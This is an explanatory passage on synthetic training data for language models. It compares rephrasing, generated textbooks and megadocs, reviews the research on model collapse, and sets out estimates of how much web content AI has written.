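A developer who is short of text can also have a model write more. Researchers call text written by a model or program synthetic data. In one large study, mixing synthetic data with web text let models reach the same loss with a fifth to a tenth as much training. In another, rewriting a small dataset many times was worth up to 1.8 times as much real text. But the model writing the text has usually learned from trillions of tokens itself, so part of the gain may be knowledge it passes on.

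The main methods are easiest to compare on a single web page. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an advertisement for an intercooler for Porsche 911s built between 1978 and 1989. An intercooler cools the air going into a turbocharged engine. The page repeats its title three times, then explains that the part has twice the cooling area of the original, so the engine gets cooler air. This lowers the risk of detonation, when fuel ignites at the wrong moment, and allows more power.

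### Generated textbooks

The first method to attract attention was to have a large model write teaching material from scratch. In 2023 researchers had GPT-4 write very simple stories and showed that a tiny model could learn to write fluently from these alone. Microsoft then trained its small phi models on a mixture of web text and textbook-like material written by a larger model. According to *BeyondWeb* (2025), a report by DatologyAI, which sells data preparation, the phi models outperformed models up to ten times their size.

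In Kang and colleagues' version of the method, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model reads a web page and outlines a ten-chapter textbook for one of four audiences, from schoolchildren to experts. It then writes each chapter from the outline alone, in about 450 tokens, often including exercises and answers. From the Porsche page, it might outline a book about turbocharged engines. To write the chapter on detonation, it would have to draw on what it learned in training, because its input would no longer include the page.

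Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *Rephrasing the Web*, criticise this approach as expensive, because the phi developers needed GPT-3.5 to write billions of tokens. They add that the developers choose the topics. If benchmarks cover those topics, a high score may come from that choice rather than from the quality of the writing. Kang and colleagues report that the developers of phi-4, a later model in the series, acknowledge that text written this way can have a weak factual basis and make a model more likely to invent things.

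### Rewriting web pages

Rephrasing avoids some of these problems by giving the facts to the model that writes the text. Maini and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter model rewrite passages from the C4 web collection in four styles: prose simple enough for a toddler, prose like Wikipedia's, terse and difficult prose, and questions and answers. They limited each passage to 300 tokens because the model tended to lose information from longer ones. They then trained new models on equal amounts of original and rewritten text, partly so that the models could still read messy writing.

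Kang and colleagues' Wikipedia-style version of the Porsche page has three tidy paragraphs and keeps nearly all the facts. The generator added an unsupported claim that the part is an ideal choice for owners who want better performance. The question-and-answer version has real mistakes. One question is about the cooling area of Porsche's original part, and the answer given is that it is 100% larger than that of the original part. Another question is about where the bolts go, because the generator took the verb in "bolts in stock location" for a noun.

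Rewriting helped even with mistakes like these. Maini and colleagues' 1.3-billion-parameter model averaged 49.4% on eight tests of general understanding when it trained on 85 billion tokens of C4 plus rewritten versions, compared with 47.4% for C4 alone. Doubling the amount of C4 did not help. About two-fifths of the improvement came from a single test of truthfulness, so scores on the other seven rose by less than two points on average.

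Later projects changed which pages to rewrite and how. For *Nemotron-CC* (2024), Nvidia used a program to select good web pages and had a model rewrite them using various prompts. The part of the dataset made from the best pages has 1.5 trillion tokens, according to DatologyAI's *BeyondWeb*. DatologyAI's method also combines several kinds of rewriting, and with it an 8-billion-parameter model needed 23 billion training tokens to match one trained on 180 billion tokens of ordinary web text. This 7.7-fold reduction probably overstates the effect of rewriting, because DatologyAI started from carefully selected pages and compared the result with very lightly filtered text.

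DatologyAI's smaller experiments are more informative. The company trained models with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens each. Half of the text was good web pages, and the table shows how the average score on 14 benchmarks varied with what made up the other half.

| Other half of the training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| The same good pages again | 45.5 |
| Unselected web pages | 45.6 |
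| Different good pages | 46.2 |
| Continuations of the good pages, written by a model | 46.2 |
| Summaries of the good pages | 46.7 |
| Textbooks, blog posts and stories generated from scratch | 47.1 |
| Unselected web pages, rewritten | 48.6 |
| The same good pages, rewritten | 49.2 |
| DatologyAI's full method | 50.4 |

Rewriting the same pages helped more than adding different ones, so the benefit can't come only from having more text. Part of it comes from density, since summaries written with a one-line prompt did nearly as well as the generated textbooks, which required a larger model and a curated list of topics. Format may also contribute, because less than 3% of web text is conversational and most benchmarks consist of questions. But adding more real conversations improved scores only modestly, and the benefit soon levelled off.

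The three-point gain from rewriting unselected pages is the most useful result in the table for a developer who is running out of text. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes a similar result for a German model with 2.7 billion parameters. Its developers took 84 billion tokens of German text that had scored poorly for educational value and had an 8-billion-parameter model rewrite it as textbooks or blog posts. A model trained only on the rewritten text did about as well as models trained on original text with higher scores. The rewritten text came to 73 billion tokens, because the rewriting model left out repetition and chatter. Rewriting each page once can therefore make more of the existing text worth using, but it doesn't produce more text.

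If 20% of the indexed web is good enough to train on, the other 80% contains about 400 trillion tokens. Having an 8-billion-parameter model read and rewrite all of them would take roughly 10^25 operations, or about 1% of the estimated compute of GPT-6 Astra. Compute would therefore not be an obstacle, but much of that text may be spam or lists of products, and no experiment has shown that rewriting makes the worst pages useful.

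The gain could also come from the extra computation that rewriting takes. *RePro* (2025) tested this with 1-billion-parameter models. The researchers gave the comparison model as much compute as rewriting and training had taken together, and trained it for four passes over the best 29 billion tokens of a 72-billion-token collection. The model trained with rewritten text still did better in all five task categories. This was a strong comparison, because four passes over good text are nearly as useful as new text.

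### Connecting the ideas in a small collection

Rewriting works less well when the collection is very small. A company might want a model to learn its internal manuals, in which each fact appears once. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) studied this problem with 265 articles and short books totalling 1.3 million tokens.

Their method, EntiGraph, first has a model list the important people, places and concepts in a document. For the Porsche page, the list might include the intercooler, cooling area, air temperature, detonation and boost pressure. The model then takes two or three items at a time and, with the document in its prompt, writes about how they are related. One passage would link cooling area to air temperature, and another would link cooling area directly to detonation, which the page connects only through a chain of steps. A book with 50 such items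 has 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three, so even a short text can produce a great many different passages.

GPT-4 wrote 455 million tokens in this way, 350 times as many as in the original books. The researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on this text, then asked it 4,609 multiple-choice questions about the books without letting it see them. Its accuracy rose from 39.5% to 56.2%. Training on the original books alone slightly lowered accuracy. Simple rephrasing helped much less than EntiGraph, and the researchers stopped it at 38 million tokens because accuracy was rising slowly. The original Llama model scored 60.4% when it could look up passages in the books, and the model trained on EntiGraph's text scored 62.6% when it could do the same.

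Yang and colleagues explain the gain with a simple model of learning, in which a language model learns every link that its training text states but none that it would have to infer. If the text links A to B and B to C, the language model learns those two links but not the one from A to C. If a generator infers the link from A to C and writes it down, the language model can memorise that link too.

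The source limits how far this can go. Suppose each item has links to λ others on average, chosen at random. In a large collection, the share of all pairs that some chain connects is about

(1 − ρ)², where ρ is the smallest solution of ρ = e^(λ(ρ − 1)).

With 1,000 items and λ = 3, ρ is 0.06, and chains connect about 88% of pairs even though the source directly states only 0.3% of the possible links. With λ = 1.5, ρ is 0.42 and chains connect only 34%. In this model, accuracy rises quickly at first, then slowly, and stops rising once the generator has written down everything the source implies. The real language model's accuracy followed the predicted shape up to 455 million tokens, though it had not yet levelled off.

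On this explanation, synthetic text makes up for weak generalisation, because models are poor at drawing such conclusions themselves. A model that reliably worked out the link from A to C during training would gain much less from EntiGraph.

### How much synthetic text to use

Kang and colleagues, mainly at Meta, ran the most thorough comparison of rephrased text and generated textbooks. They trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens of unfiltered web text, Wikipedia-style rewrites, question-and-answer rewrites, generated textbooks, or mixtures of these. They compared the models' losses on 14 kinds of English text, including books, court opinions and medical papers, and on a set of Wikipedia articles.

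Models trained only on rewritten text did no better than those trained on web text, and models trained only on textbooks did clearly worse. But when the amount of data was large, models trained on one-third rewritten text and two-thirds web text needed only a fifth to a tenth as many tokens to reach the same loss as models trained on web text alone. The proportions mattered more for textbooks. Models trained on one-third textbooks overtook those trained on web text after about 20 billion tokens, while models trained on two-thirds textbooks stayed behind.

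To find the best proportions, the team trained about 400 of the models on mixtures with between 0% and 100% synthetic text.

| Synthetic text | Best share of the training set |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia-style rewrites | About 30% at every size tested |
| Questions and answers | About 50% for small models and datasets, falling towards 30% for larger ones |
| Textbooks | Often below 5% for small models and datasets, rising with size |

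For Wikipedia-style rewrites, a 30% share also generally did better than the 50% that Maini and colleagues had used. The team tried to explain this by comparing how often individual words appeared in the training and test text. Unfiltered web text had the widest vocabulary and matched the test text most closely, yet it didn't give the lowest loss. A good mixture therefore seems to need both the variety of web text and the clarity of rewritten text, but nobody has a formula for the right proportions.

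The finding that rewritten text is no use by itself seems to conflict with the German result and with Maini and colleagues' tests, in which a model trained only on rewritten text scored as well as one trained on a mixture. The results probably differ because the studies measured different things. Training on only one tidy style raises a model's loss on a wide range of documents, but doesn't lower its score on multiple-choice science questions.

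A larger generator didn't reliably write better training text. The team had Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters rewrite the same pages, then trained 1-billion-parameter models on the results. The 8-billion model's text was consistently better than the 3-billion model's. The 70-billion model's Wikipedia-style text was consistently worse than the 8-billion model's, and its questions and answers were about as good. The team suggests that the largest model may have followed the instructions differently or written with less variety. DatologyAI also found that making the generator larger than about 3 billion parameters brought little further improvement.

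The figure of five to ten times calls for caution. It comes from a comparison with unfiltered web text, but developers already remove the worst of that text. The results for more than 200 billion tokens are extrapolated from fitted curves, in some cases to 8 trillion tokens. Synthetic text also seemed to help less as models got larger.

The figure also leaves out the compute needed to write the text. A 7-billion-parameter generator uses about 14 billion operations for each token it reads or writes, while training a 1-billion-parameter model takes about 6 billion per token. If a third of the training tokens are synthetic and the generator reads one token for each one it writes, the total compute per training token is about 2.6 times that of training alone. The real saving for such a small model is therefore closer to a factor of two to four. For a model with 100 billion parameters, the same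 generator would add less than 2% to the training compute.

### Thirty-two versions of each page

Kang and colleagues had plenty of web text, so their results are mostly about saving compute. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) tested how far synthetic text can stretch a fixed supply of web text. They used the same kind of set-up as in their ensemble experiments, with 200 million tokens of web text, a 300-million-parameter model, strong weight decay and as much compute as needed. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 rewrote each of the 164,000 documents up to 32 times in the style of Wikipedia.

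The loss on ordinary web text fell from 3.55 with no synthetic text to 3.41 with 32 rephrasings, and had nearly stopped falling by then. This is a hard test because none of the rewritten text looks like ordinary web text. The team converted these losses to amounts of text using the curve from the earlier experiments for the standard training method, L = 1.89 + 1.30/D^0.23, where D is the number of unique tokens in billions. A loss of 3.55 corresponds to about 0.34 billion tokens and a loss of 3.41 to about 0.51 billion. The ratio of the two amounts, 1.48 when calculated from unrounded values, is the data efficiency of the rephrasings.

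The researchers then tried turning all the versions of a document into one long document, which they call a megadoc. The simpler way is to join the 32 rephrasings end to end and put the original last. The other way is to stretch the original by having Llama add a short passage at each of 32 evenly spaced points. Each passage gives reasoning and background that lead from the text before it to the text after it.

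| Method, with 32 additions per document | Synthetic tokens | Data efficiency | Gain on three benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rephrasings | 3.7 billion | 1.48 | 5% |
| Rephrasings joined into one document | 3.7 billion | 1.64 | 6% |
| Original stretched with reasoning | 2.2 billion | 1.80 | 9% |

The token counts in the table are calculated from the average lengths of a rephrasing (708 tokens) and a passage of reasoning (424). The 3.7 billion tokens of separate rephrasings replaced only about 96 million tokens of new web text, or one real token for every 39 synthetic ones. The stretched documents replaced about one real token for every 14 synthetic ones.

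Joining the rephrasings helps, which is surprising because the model can read only 4,096 tokens at a time and a joined document has about 24,000. Kim and colleagues suspect that putting the original last makes training more useful, because the model must predict a detailed text from a vaguer version of it. Megadocs also delayed overfitting. With 32 additions per document, the best number of passes over the real text was 32 for both kinds of megadoc, compared with 16 for separate rephrasings. When the team trained on megadocs using the settings for separate rephrasings, the megadocs still did better, but their advantage no longer grew with the number of versions. Megadocs also lowered the loss on short documents, of about 600 tokens or fewer.

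Adding real text separately still helped. In a smaller test with two rephrasings per document, training on the joined documents alone gave a loss of 3.52, and mixing in the real documents separately lowered it to 3.46.

### Where the added information comes from

A rewritten page seems to contain nothing that was not in the original, and there is a theorem to this effect. Suppose W is some fact about the world, D is the collection of documents and S is synthetic text made only from D. The data processing inequality states that

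I(W; S) ≤ I(W; D),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. No amount of rewriting can reveal more about W than the documents already do.

The inequality doesn't rule out a benefit, because it concerns what an ideal reader could learn, and language models are far from ideal. For example, a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often can't answer questions that require "B is A". Adding the reversed sentences to the training set helps the model, even though they would give an ideal reader no new information.

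The inequality also assumes that the generator learned only from D. In most of these experiments, it had learned from far more. Llama 3 trained on about 15 trillion tokens, 75,000 times as many as the 200 million that Kim and colleagues gave their small models. When Llama rewrites a page, it can add facts, correct mistakes and use better phrasing that it learned elsewhere. Part of the apparent gain in data efficiency may therefore be distillation, with the small model benefiting from human text that the experiment does not count.

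Distillation is useful for training a small model, but less so for building the world's best model. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) cites evidence that text from a stronger model can be about seven times as effective as real text, but that a model trained on it soon stops improving at around its teacher's level. A company that already has the strongest model has no better one to distil from.

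The size of this effect probably depends on the method. A generated textbook contains mostly the generator's knowledge, while a rephrasing contains less of it. The stretched documents contain more of it than they appear to, because Kim and colleagues' prompt told Llama to supply missing background knowledge. The researchers say they worry more about distillation with this method, which gave the figure of 1.80.

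They give several reasons for thinking that distillation isn't the whole explanation. If small models gain only because they are much weaker than the generator, stronger ones should gain less. Instead, when the team trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on the same text, the loss fell by at least 0.06 more than it had for the 300-million-parameter models. This is suggestive, but a model trained on 200 million tokens is still far weaker than Llama whatever its size, and a larger one may simply distil more from Llama.

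A better argument is that making the generator larger eventually stops helping. A 70-billion-parameter model has learned many more facts than one with 8 billion, so its text would be better if the value of rephrasing came from those facts. Kang and colleagues found that it wasn't. Kim and colleagues compare rephrasing to blurring or cropping photographs, which helps image models learn even though it adds no information. However, even the 8-billion-parameter model has learned far more than any 200 million tokens contain, so Kang and colleagues' result doesn't rule out distillation in Kim and colleagues' experiments.

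The EntiGraph experiment comes closest to ruling out one kind of distillation, in which a model learns only facts that the model writing the text had already memorised. GPT-4 wrote the text but answered only 51.3% of questions about the books correctly when it couldn't see them. The much smaller Llama model reached 56.2% after training on that text, so it must have learned things about the books that GPT-4 had not memorised. GPT-4's ability to read a book and explain it well may still have been essential.

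### Generators that learned from the same text

Researchers can avoid relying on a stronger model by having a model write its own training text. Kim and colleagues describe an experiment by Suhas Kotha and others that used the books from the EntiGraph study. Training Llama 3.1 repeatedly on the books raised its accuracy by at most 3.5%, while training it on 840 million tokens of its own rephrasings raised accuracy by 16.6%. A model can therefore learn more from its own rephrasings of a book than from the book itself. The model writing the text had to be good enough, however, and text from a version with 1 billion parameters was useless or even harmful.

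This also casts some doubt on the conclusion that simple rephrasing can't teach a model the contents of a small collection. Yang and colleagues stopped at 38 million tokens of rephrasings, and Kotha used 22 times as many. But Llama had already learned to read and rewrite from trillions of tokens, so Kotha's experiment doesn't show what a model could do with only the text it was rewriting.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, got closer to that. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model from scratch on 10 billion tokens of web text. They then searched the same text for pairs of related documents, such as a scientific paper and a program based on it, and trained the model further to write the second document when given the first. They had it write 75 billion tokens of new documents based on the old ones, then trained a model on the old and new documents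 together.

One of the original documents is a web user's guide to coffeehouses in San Diego. The model used it to write an essay about espresso machines and coffee beans that hardly mentions any coffeehouse, and a promotional piece comparing San Diego with New York. The promotional piece describes the baristas at Café Lestat as amazing, whereas the web user had complained that they didn't know how to make espresso.

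The researchers compared three models, each trained on 200 billion tokens. The first trained on the 10 billion real tokens 20 times and averaged 47.7% on six question-answering tests. The second trained on the real tokens 12.5 times and the synthetic tokens once, and averaged 50.0%. The third trained on 200 billion unique real tokens and averaged 53.2%. The synthetic text therefore gave 42% of the improvement that came from having 20 times as much real text, without using a stronger model to write it.

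In a larger experiment, with 50 billion real tokens and a trillion tokens of training, the share was 48%, but that figure is less reliable. The team ran out of text, so the comparison model had 482 billion unique tokens, about ten times as many rather than 20 times. The model with synthetic text also beat the one with far more real text on two of the six tests, so some of the differences are probably noise. On ordinary web text, synthetic data improved perplexity only about a sixth as much as the extra real text did.

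About 15% of the documents the model wrote in the first experiment had factual errors, compared with 2% of real ones. The rate fell to 9% in the second experiment, in which the generator had learned from more text. Even so, training on the text helped, perhaps because the model learned from it how different kinds of document relate to the same subject.

The generator wasn't completely independent of outside text, because the team used a small model from Alibaba to find the pairs of related documents. That model only had to judge whether two documents were related, so it is unlikely to explain much of the gain. The team also used the same training settings for every run, and a comparison model with stronger weight decay might have performed better.

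Yang and colleagues attribute the improvement to a weakness in how transformers learn. Ordinary pretraining treats each document separately, and a better model would infer by itself how two documents about the same thing are related. Synthetic text makes that relationship explicit. If later architectures are better at inferring such relationships, they may need less synthetic text.

Kim and colleagues also found that self-generated text varies in usefulness. In their ensemble experiments, they trained a new model on text that an existing model had written without a source document. This improved a single model, but an unlimited ensemble of such models would have an estimated loss of 3.32, no better than the 3.31 for an ensemble trained on real text alone. With Llama's rephrasings, the estimated limit was at least 0.12 lower. The experiment can't show whether this difference came from having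 a source document or from Llama's additional knowledge.

Two other projects try to generate text suited to what a model still needs to learn. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) describes a generator that rewrites a limited collection of real documents. Whenever the model being trained stops improving, the researchers update the generator to write text the model would learn more from, and they reward the generator for staying faithful to the source. The generator in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* uses no source documents. It writes computer programs whose output a second model learns to predict, and it gets a higher reward for programs at the limit of what that model can do. The second model's loss on real text fell predictably with more compute. A model can learn general patterns such as repetition and nesting from programs, but not facts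 about the world, such as where Dante was born.

### What developers disclose

Many developers now use synthetic text in pretraining, but few say how much. In 2025 *BeyondWeb* named Kimi K2, Qwen2.5, Grok and GPT-5 as models whose developers had reported substantial use of rephrasing or meaningful gains from it, but it gave no amounts. DatologyAI, the company behind the paper, has a commercial interest in the method's popularity. Its own synthetic text went into the 7-trillion-token training set of AFM-4.5B, a small model from Arcee AI.

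Kang and colleagues had a somewhat different impression in the same year, that synthetic text was commonly used for small models and in particular phases of training, but less so in pretraining the largest models. For example, they mention that Meta used synthetic reasoning data for Llama 4 in a separate phase after pretraining. The two accounts are compatible if synthetic text is a modest part of large developers' training text.

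Open projects give more detail. The developers of the German model report the generator, the styles and the exact number of tokens before and after rewriting. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) compares prompts, generators and source texts, and introduces FinePhrase, a dataset of 486 billion tokens made with the best combination. If Nvidia used each of its 1.5 trillion rewritten tokens once, they would make up 6% of the 25 trillion tokens it used to train Nemotron 3 Super.

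These amounts are well below the 30% that worked best in Kang and colleagues' experiments, but the companies with the largest models could be using far more. If 30% of a 33-trillion-token training set were rewritten web pages, it would contain about 23 trillion tokens of human writing, and fewer unique tokens if the developer had repeated any text.

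## Does training on model output degrade models?

Most experiments with synthetic text last for one round, in which one model writes text and another trains on it. If the second model then writes the training text for a third, and this continues, errors can build up, a problem researchers call model collapse. Models get steadily worse when synthetic text replaces human text in every round. They mostly don't when developers keep the human text and add synthetic text to it, although the added text may not help much. Even developers who don't generate text face this problem, because AI has written or edited about a quarter of the pages on the public web.

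### A copy of a copy

A model of a single number is enough to show how collapse works. Suppose heights in some population follow a normal distribution with an average of 170 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm. A researcher measures 100 people and fits a normal distribution by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean m and variance v that make the sample most probable:

m = (1/n) Σ xᵢ and v = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − m)²

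The researcher then throws the measurements away, draws 100 artificial heights from the fitted distribution, fits a new distribution to those, and repeats.

Because v is calculated from distances to the sample's own average, not the true one, it tends to be slightly too low. Its expected value is (1 − 1/n) times the true variance. With 100 samples, the expected variance falls by 1% in each generation, and after 100 generations it is 0.99^100 of the original, or about 37%. The table shows a distribution whose variance falls at exactly this rate.

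| Distance from the average height | Original | After 10 generations | After 100 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 10 cm | 68% | 71% | 90% |
| More than 20 cm | 4.6% | 3.5% | 0.1% |
| More than 30 cm | 0.27% | 0.16% | 0.00007% |

After ten generations, the middle of the distribution has hardly changed, but the share of extremely tall and short people has fallen by two-fifths. After 100 generations, that share has fallen from 1 in 370 to about 1 in 1.4 million. The average also drifts, typically by about 8 cm over 100 generations, because no real measurements correct it.

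Dividing by n − 1 instead of n stops the expected variance from falling, but does not prevent collapse. The random errors multiply from one generation to the next, so the variance shrinks in most runs but becomes huge in a few. After 100 generations, half the runs have less than about 36% of the original variance. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) prove in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that the variance eventually shrinks to zero even with these unbiased estimates.

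Facts can disappear in a similar way. If one document in 100 mentions a fact, a random sample of 100 documents misses it 37% of the time, and a model trained only on that sample can't pass it on. A fact that appears in one document in ten is missing from only about one sample in 38,000.

Larger samples slow the process a lot. With a million heights in each generation, the expected variance would fall by only 0.01% over 100 generations. Sampling therefore has little effect on common patterns in a dataset of trillions of tokens, though some facts are rare enough that they could be lost from a dataset of any size. Shumailov and colleagues also describe two kinds of error that more data does not remove. A model may be too simple for its data, like a single bell curve fitted to data with two peaks, and the training method may have its own biases.

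### Nine generations of a language model

Shumailov and colleagues tested this with OPT-125m, a Meta language model with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, split the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, and had the model write the 64 tokens after each block. These continuations formed a new dataset of the same size for training the next generation. They continued for nine generations and ran the whole experiment five times.

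Fine-tuning OPT on real Wikipedia articles lowered its perplexity on test articles from 115 to 34. Perplexity was 20 to 28 points higher for later generations trained only on generated text, though these models still predicted Wikipedia better than OPT had before fine-tuning. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original articles, perplexity rose only slightly.

Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Over the generations, the models wrote more of the text that the first model considered likely, much as the heights cluster closer to the average. Later models also wrote some text that the first model would never have produced, because they had learned the errors of earlier ones. The researchers tried penalising repeated phrases, but this made later generations even worse.

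Two features of the experiment make collapse more likely. First, the researchers generated text using beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation instead of choosing at random, so it directly removes unusual text. Second, each generation's data replaced the last, except in the version that kept 10% of the articles. The mathematical results also assume that data is replaced. Developers don't have to replace their data, because the old human text still exists.

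### Keeping the old data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the data with adding to it. They began with linear regression, which predicts a number from d other numbers by giving each one a weight. The first model fits T real examples. It then makes predictions for the same inputs, the researchers add random noise with variance σ², and the next model trains on the results. After n generations, the expected error beyond the unavoidable noise is:

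- if new data replaces old: σ²d/(T − d − 1) × n
- if data accumulates: σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The sum in the second formula never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. Suppose σ² is 1, d is 10 and T is 111, so the first model has an error of 0.1. After 100 generations, the error is 10 with replacement and 0.163 with accumulation, and with accumulation it never exceeds 0.165. Accumulation limits the error because the newest data makes up only 1/n of the dataset, so its noise shifts the fitted weights by only 1/n as much and adds only 1/n² as much to the squared error.

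The team then trained small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on 470 million tokens of simple children's stories. In each generation, a trained model wrote a new dataset of the same size, and the team trained a fresh model either on that dataset alone (replacement) or on all the data so far (accumulation). The loss on real stories rose with each generation under replacement, but stayed the same or fell under accumulation. Choosing words less randomly made the replacement models deteriorate faster, which supports the concern about beam search.

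An accumulated dataset also gets larger, which might have explained the result. To check, the researchers replaced the data but had the models write more each time, to match the size of the accumulated dataset. The models still got worse, though more slowly, so keeping the original stories in the dataset matters.

These "real" stories came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiment did not test human writing in all its variety. Accumulation also worked less well for a model that generates faces. The model's error still rose slowly, and its pictures lost details such as glasses.

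Synthetic data can make a model worse even when the error stays bounded. In the regression example, 100 generations of accumulation produce 11,100 examples and an error of 0.163, compared with 0.1 from the original 111 examples alone. If all 11,100 examples were real, the error would be about 0.0009.

### When more data stops helping

For Gerstgrasser and colleagues, collapse means that the error grows without limit from one generation to the next. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, use the word for something less dramatic, which is that a larger dataset no longer makes the model better. They show that this can happen in a single round, even when most of the data is real. For linear regression on a large dataset, the error is approximately

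σ²d/n + p²c²

Here n is the total number of examples, p is the share that is synthetic, and c² is the average squared difference between the answers given by the rule underlying the synthetic data and those given by the true rule. More data shrinks the first term but not the second.

Suppose σ² and c² are both 1 and d is 100. If 1% of the data is synthetic, the second term is 0.0001, which equals the error from training on a million real examples. Once the dataset has a million examples, adding more data in the same proportions can at most halve the error. If 10% is synthetic, this is already true at 10,000 examples.

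Dohmatob and colleagues give 1% as an example of how small a share of synthetic data can stop the gains, and *Context Collapse* (2026) cites 0.1%. In the theory, any fixed share eventually stops the gains, so neither number is a measured threshold. This assumes that the share stays fixed as the dataset grows and that the synthetic data stays the same distance from the truth. If better generators reduce c², the limit falls with it. The proofs cover only linear models and a simplified kind of neural network.

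The linear model has to fit one rule to both kinds of data. A language model may be able to learn that encyclopedia-style rewrites and forum posts continue differently. If so, mistakes in one kind of text would do less damage to its predictions about the other.

To see whether language models behave the same way, the team mixed simple stories with versions written by a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model. Moderate amounts of synthetic text slowed the improvement from more data. They expect this improvement to level off eventually, but the experiment did not reach that point.

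These results are compatible with Kang and colleagues' finding that replacing a third of the web text with rewrites can speed up training. *Recycling the Web* (2025) found a similar benefit from mixing in rewritten pages. In both cases, the rewriting models had learned from much more text than they rewrote. Small experiments would also not reveal a limit that appears only with very large datasets, so we can't safely assume that the benefit continues indefinitely.

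The type of flaw in the synthetic data also matters. Dohmatob and colleagues assume it is systematically wrong, whereas Wang, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Data Value in the Age of Scaling*, assume it is accurate but incomplete. In their theory, the i-th most common piece of knowledge appears with a frequency proportional to i^(−β), and synthetic data covers only the k most common pieces. Under these assumptions, a model improves quickly until it has about k^β examples, then slowly until it has about k^β/π, where π is the share of real data, and then quickly again.

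For example, if β is 1.5 and k is 10,000, progress slows at about a million examples. If a tenth of the data is real, progress picks up again at about 10 million, once the real data contains enough rare knowledge. A developer who stopped at 3 million might wrongly conclude that more data would not help. Wang and colleagues saw the three phases in an experiment with 100 image classes, where the synthetic data were distorted copies of photographs, but they did not test the phases on language models.

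### How much of the web is machine-written

The best recent estimate of how much web content involves AI comes from Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They ran AI detectors on 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl and corrected for the detectors' errors using labelled text and pages from before 2022. They estimate that AI had written or edited 24% of pages by August 2026. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

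*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), found signs of AI in just 10% of English pages in July 2026. This is the share that one detector flagged, without correction for pages it missed. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release, the share was over a third, but that figure covers only pages with a publication date in their code, which Pew estimates are 10% to 15% of the total.

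Two other studies looked only at new material. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) used English pages from the Internet Archive. The search-marketing firm Graphite counted an article as AI-generated if three detection tools attributed most of its text to AI, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026).

| Study | What it counted | Date | AI-written or AI-edited |
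|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages | August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages | August 2026 | 33% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages | July 2026 | 10% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly published English websites | Mid-2025 | 35% |
| Graphite, reported by Axios | New articles | Early 2026 | About 50% |

The two estimates for English pages differ threefold, which shows how much they depend on the method. The Star's *AI-generated writing was taking over the Internet. But then something unexpected happened* (2026) reports that Graphite's share has been steady since about January 2025. The AI-generated share of the whole web could still be rising, because new pages keep joining a much larger stock of old ones. AI-generated pages also reduce the supply of new human text. Villalobos and colleagues expected the indexed web to grow by at most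 10% a year, so if models write half of what is new, human text grows by only about 5%.

Some parts of the web have much less AI text than others. Visokay and colleagues estimate the share at 29.5% for .com pages but about 6% for .edu and .gov pages. It is 27.5% on the sites with the fewest important links to them and 11.6% on the best-connected ones. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites earlier estimates of about 2.5% for Reddit posts, over 5% for new English Wikipedia articles, and roughly 40% for contributions on Medium and Quora. Developers can therefore avoid a lot of machine-written text by choosing their sources carefully.

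### Are models trained on newer text worse?

These studies counted pages but did not train models on them, so the evidence is indirect. A direct test would be to train two identical models, one on web pages collected in 2021 and the other on pages collected in 2026, with the same filtering and amount of text.

Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-written pages were 33% more similar to each other in meaning than other pages were. Researchers worry about this kind of narrowing because training on such pages would expose a model to fewer unusual ideas. Dolezal and colleagues did not find significantly more factual errors or significantly less variety in writing style in months with more AI text.

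Language models have also kept improving as AI text has spread. OpenAI's pretraining loss, for example, has fallen faster since early 2026. That loss is measured on code, though, and better training methods could be hiding some damage from web text. Even so, if newer web text harms these models, the harm has so far been smaller than the gains from everything else.

The web also differs from the loops in the experiments. People choose which AI text to publish and often edit it or supply the facts, and the text comes from many different models. Dolezal and colleagues note that it is still unclear whether collapse happens only when a model learns from its own predecessors' output, or also when it learns from a mixture of different models' output.

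### What causes collapse and what prevents it

Models are most likely to collapse when each generation is trained only on the output of the one before. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites experiments in which repeated training on purely synthetic text brought diminishing gains, and then losses. It also cites evidence that models become more fragile when their synthetic text comes from only a few sources. Generating only the most probable text speeds up the loss of rare material.

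Keeping human text in the training data is the best-supported protection against collapse. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) summarises research on image models in which repeated training on model output avoided collapse only if enough human data was retained or mixed in. The amount needed is less clear. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) cites evidence that small, fixed proportions of real data don't prevent collapse, although 10% nearly prevented it in Shumailov and colleagues' experiment.

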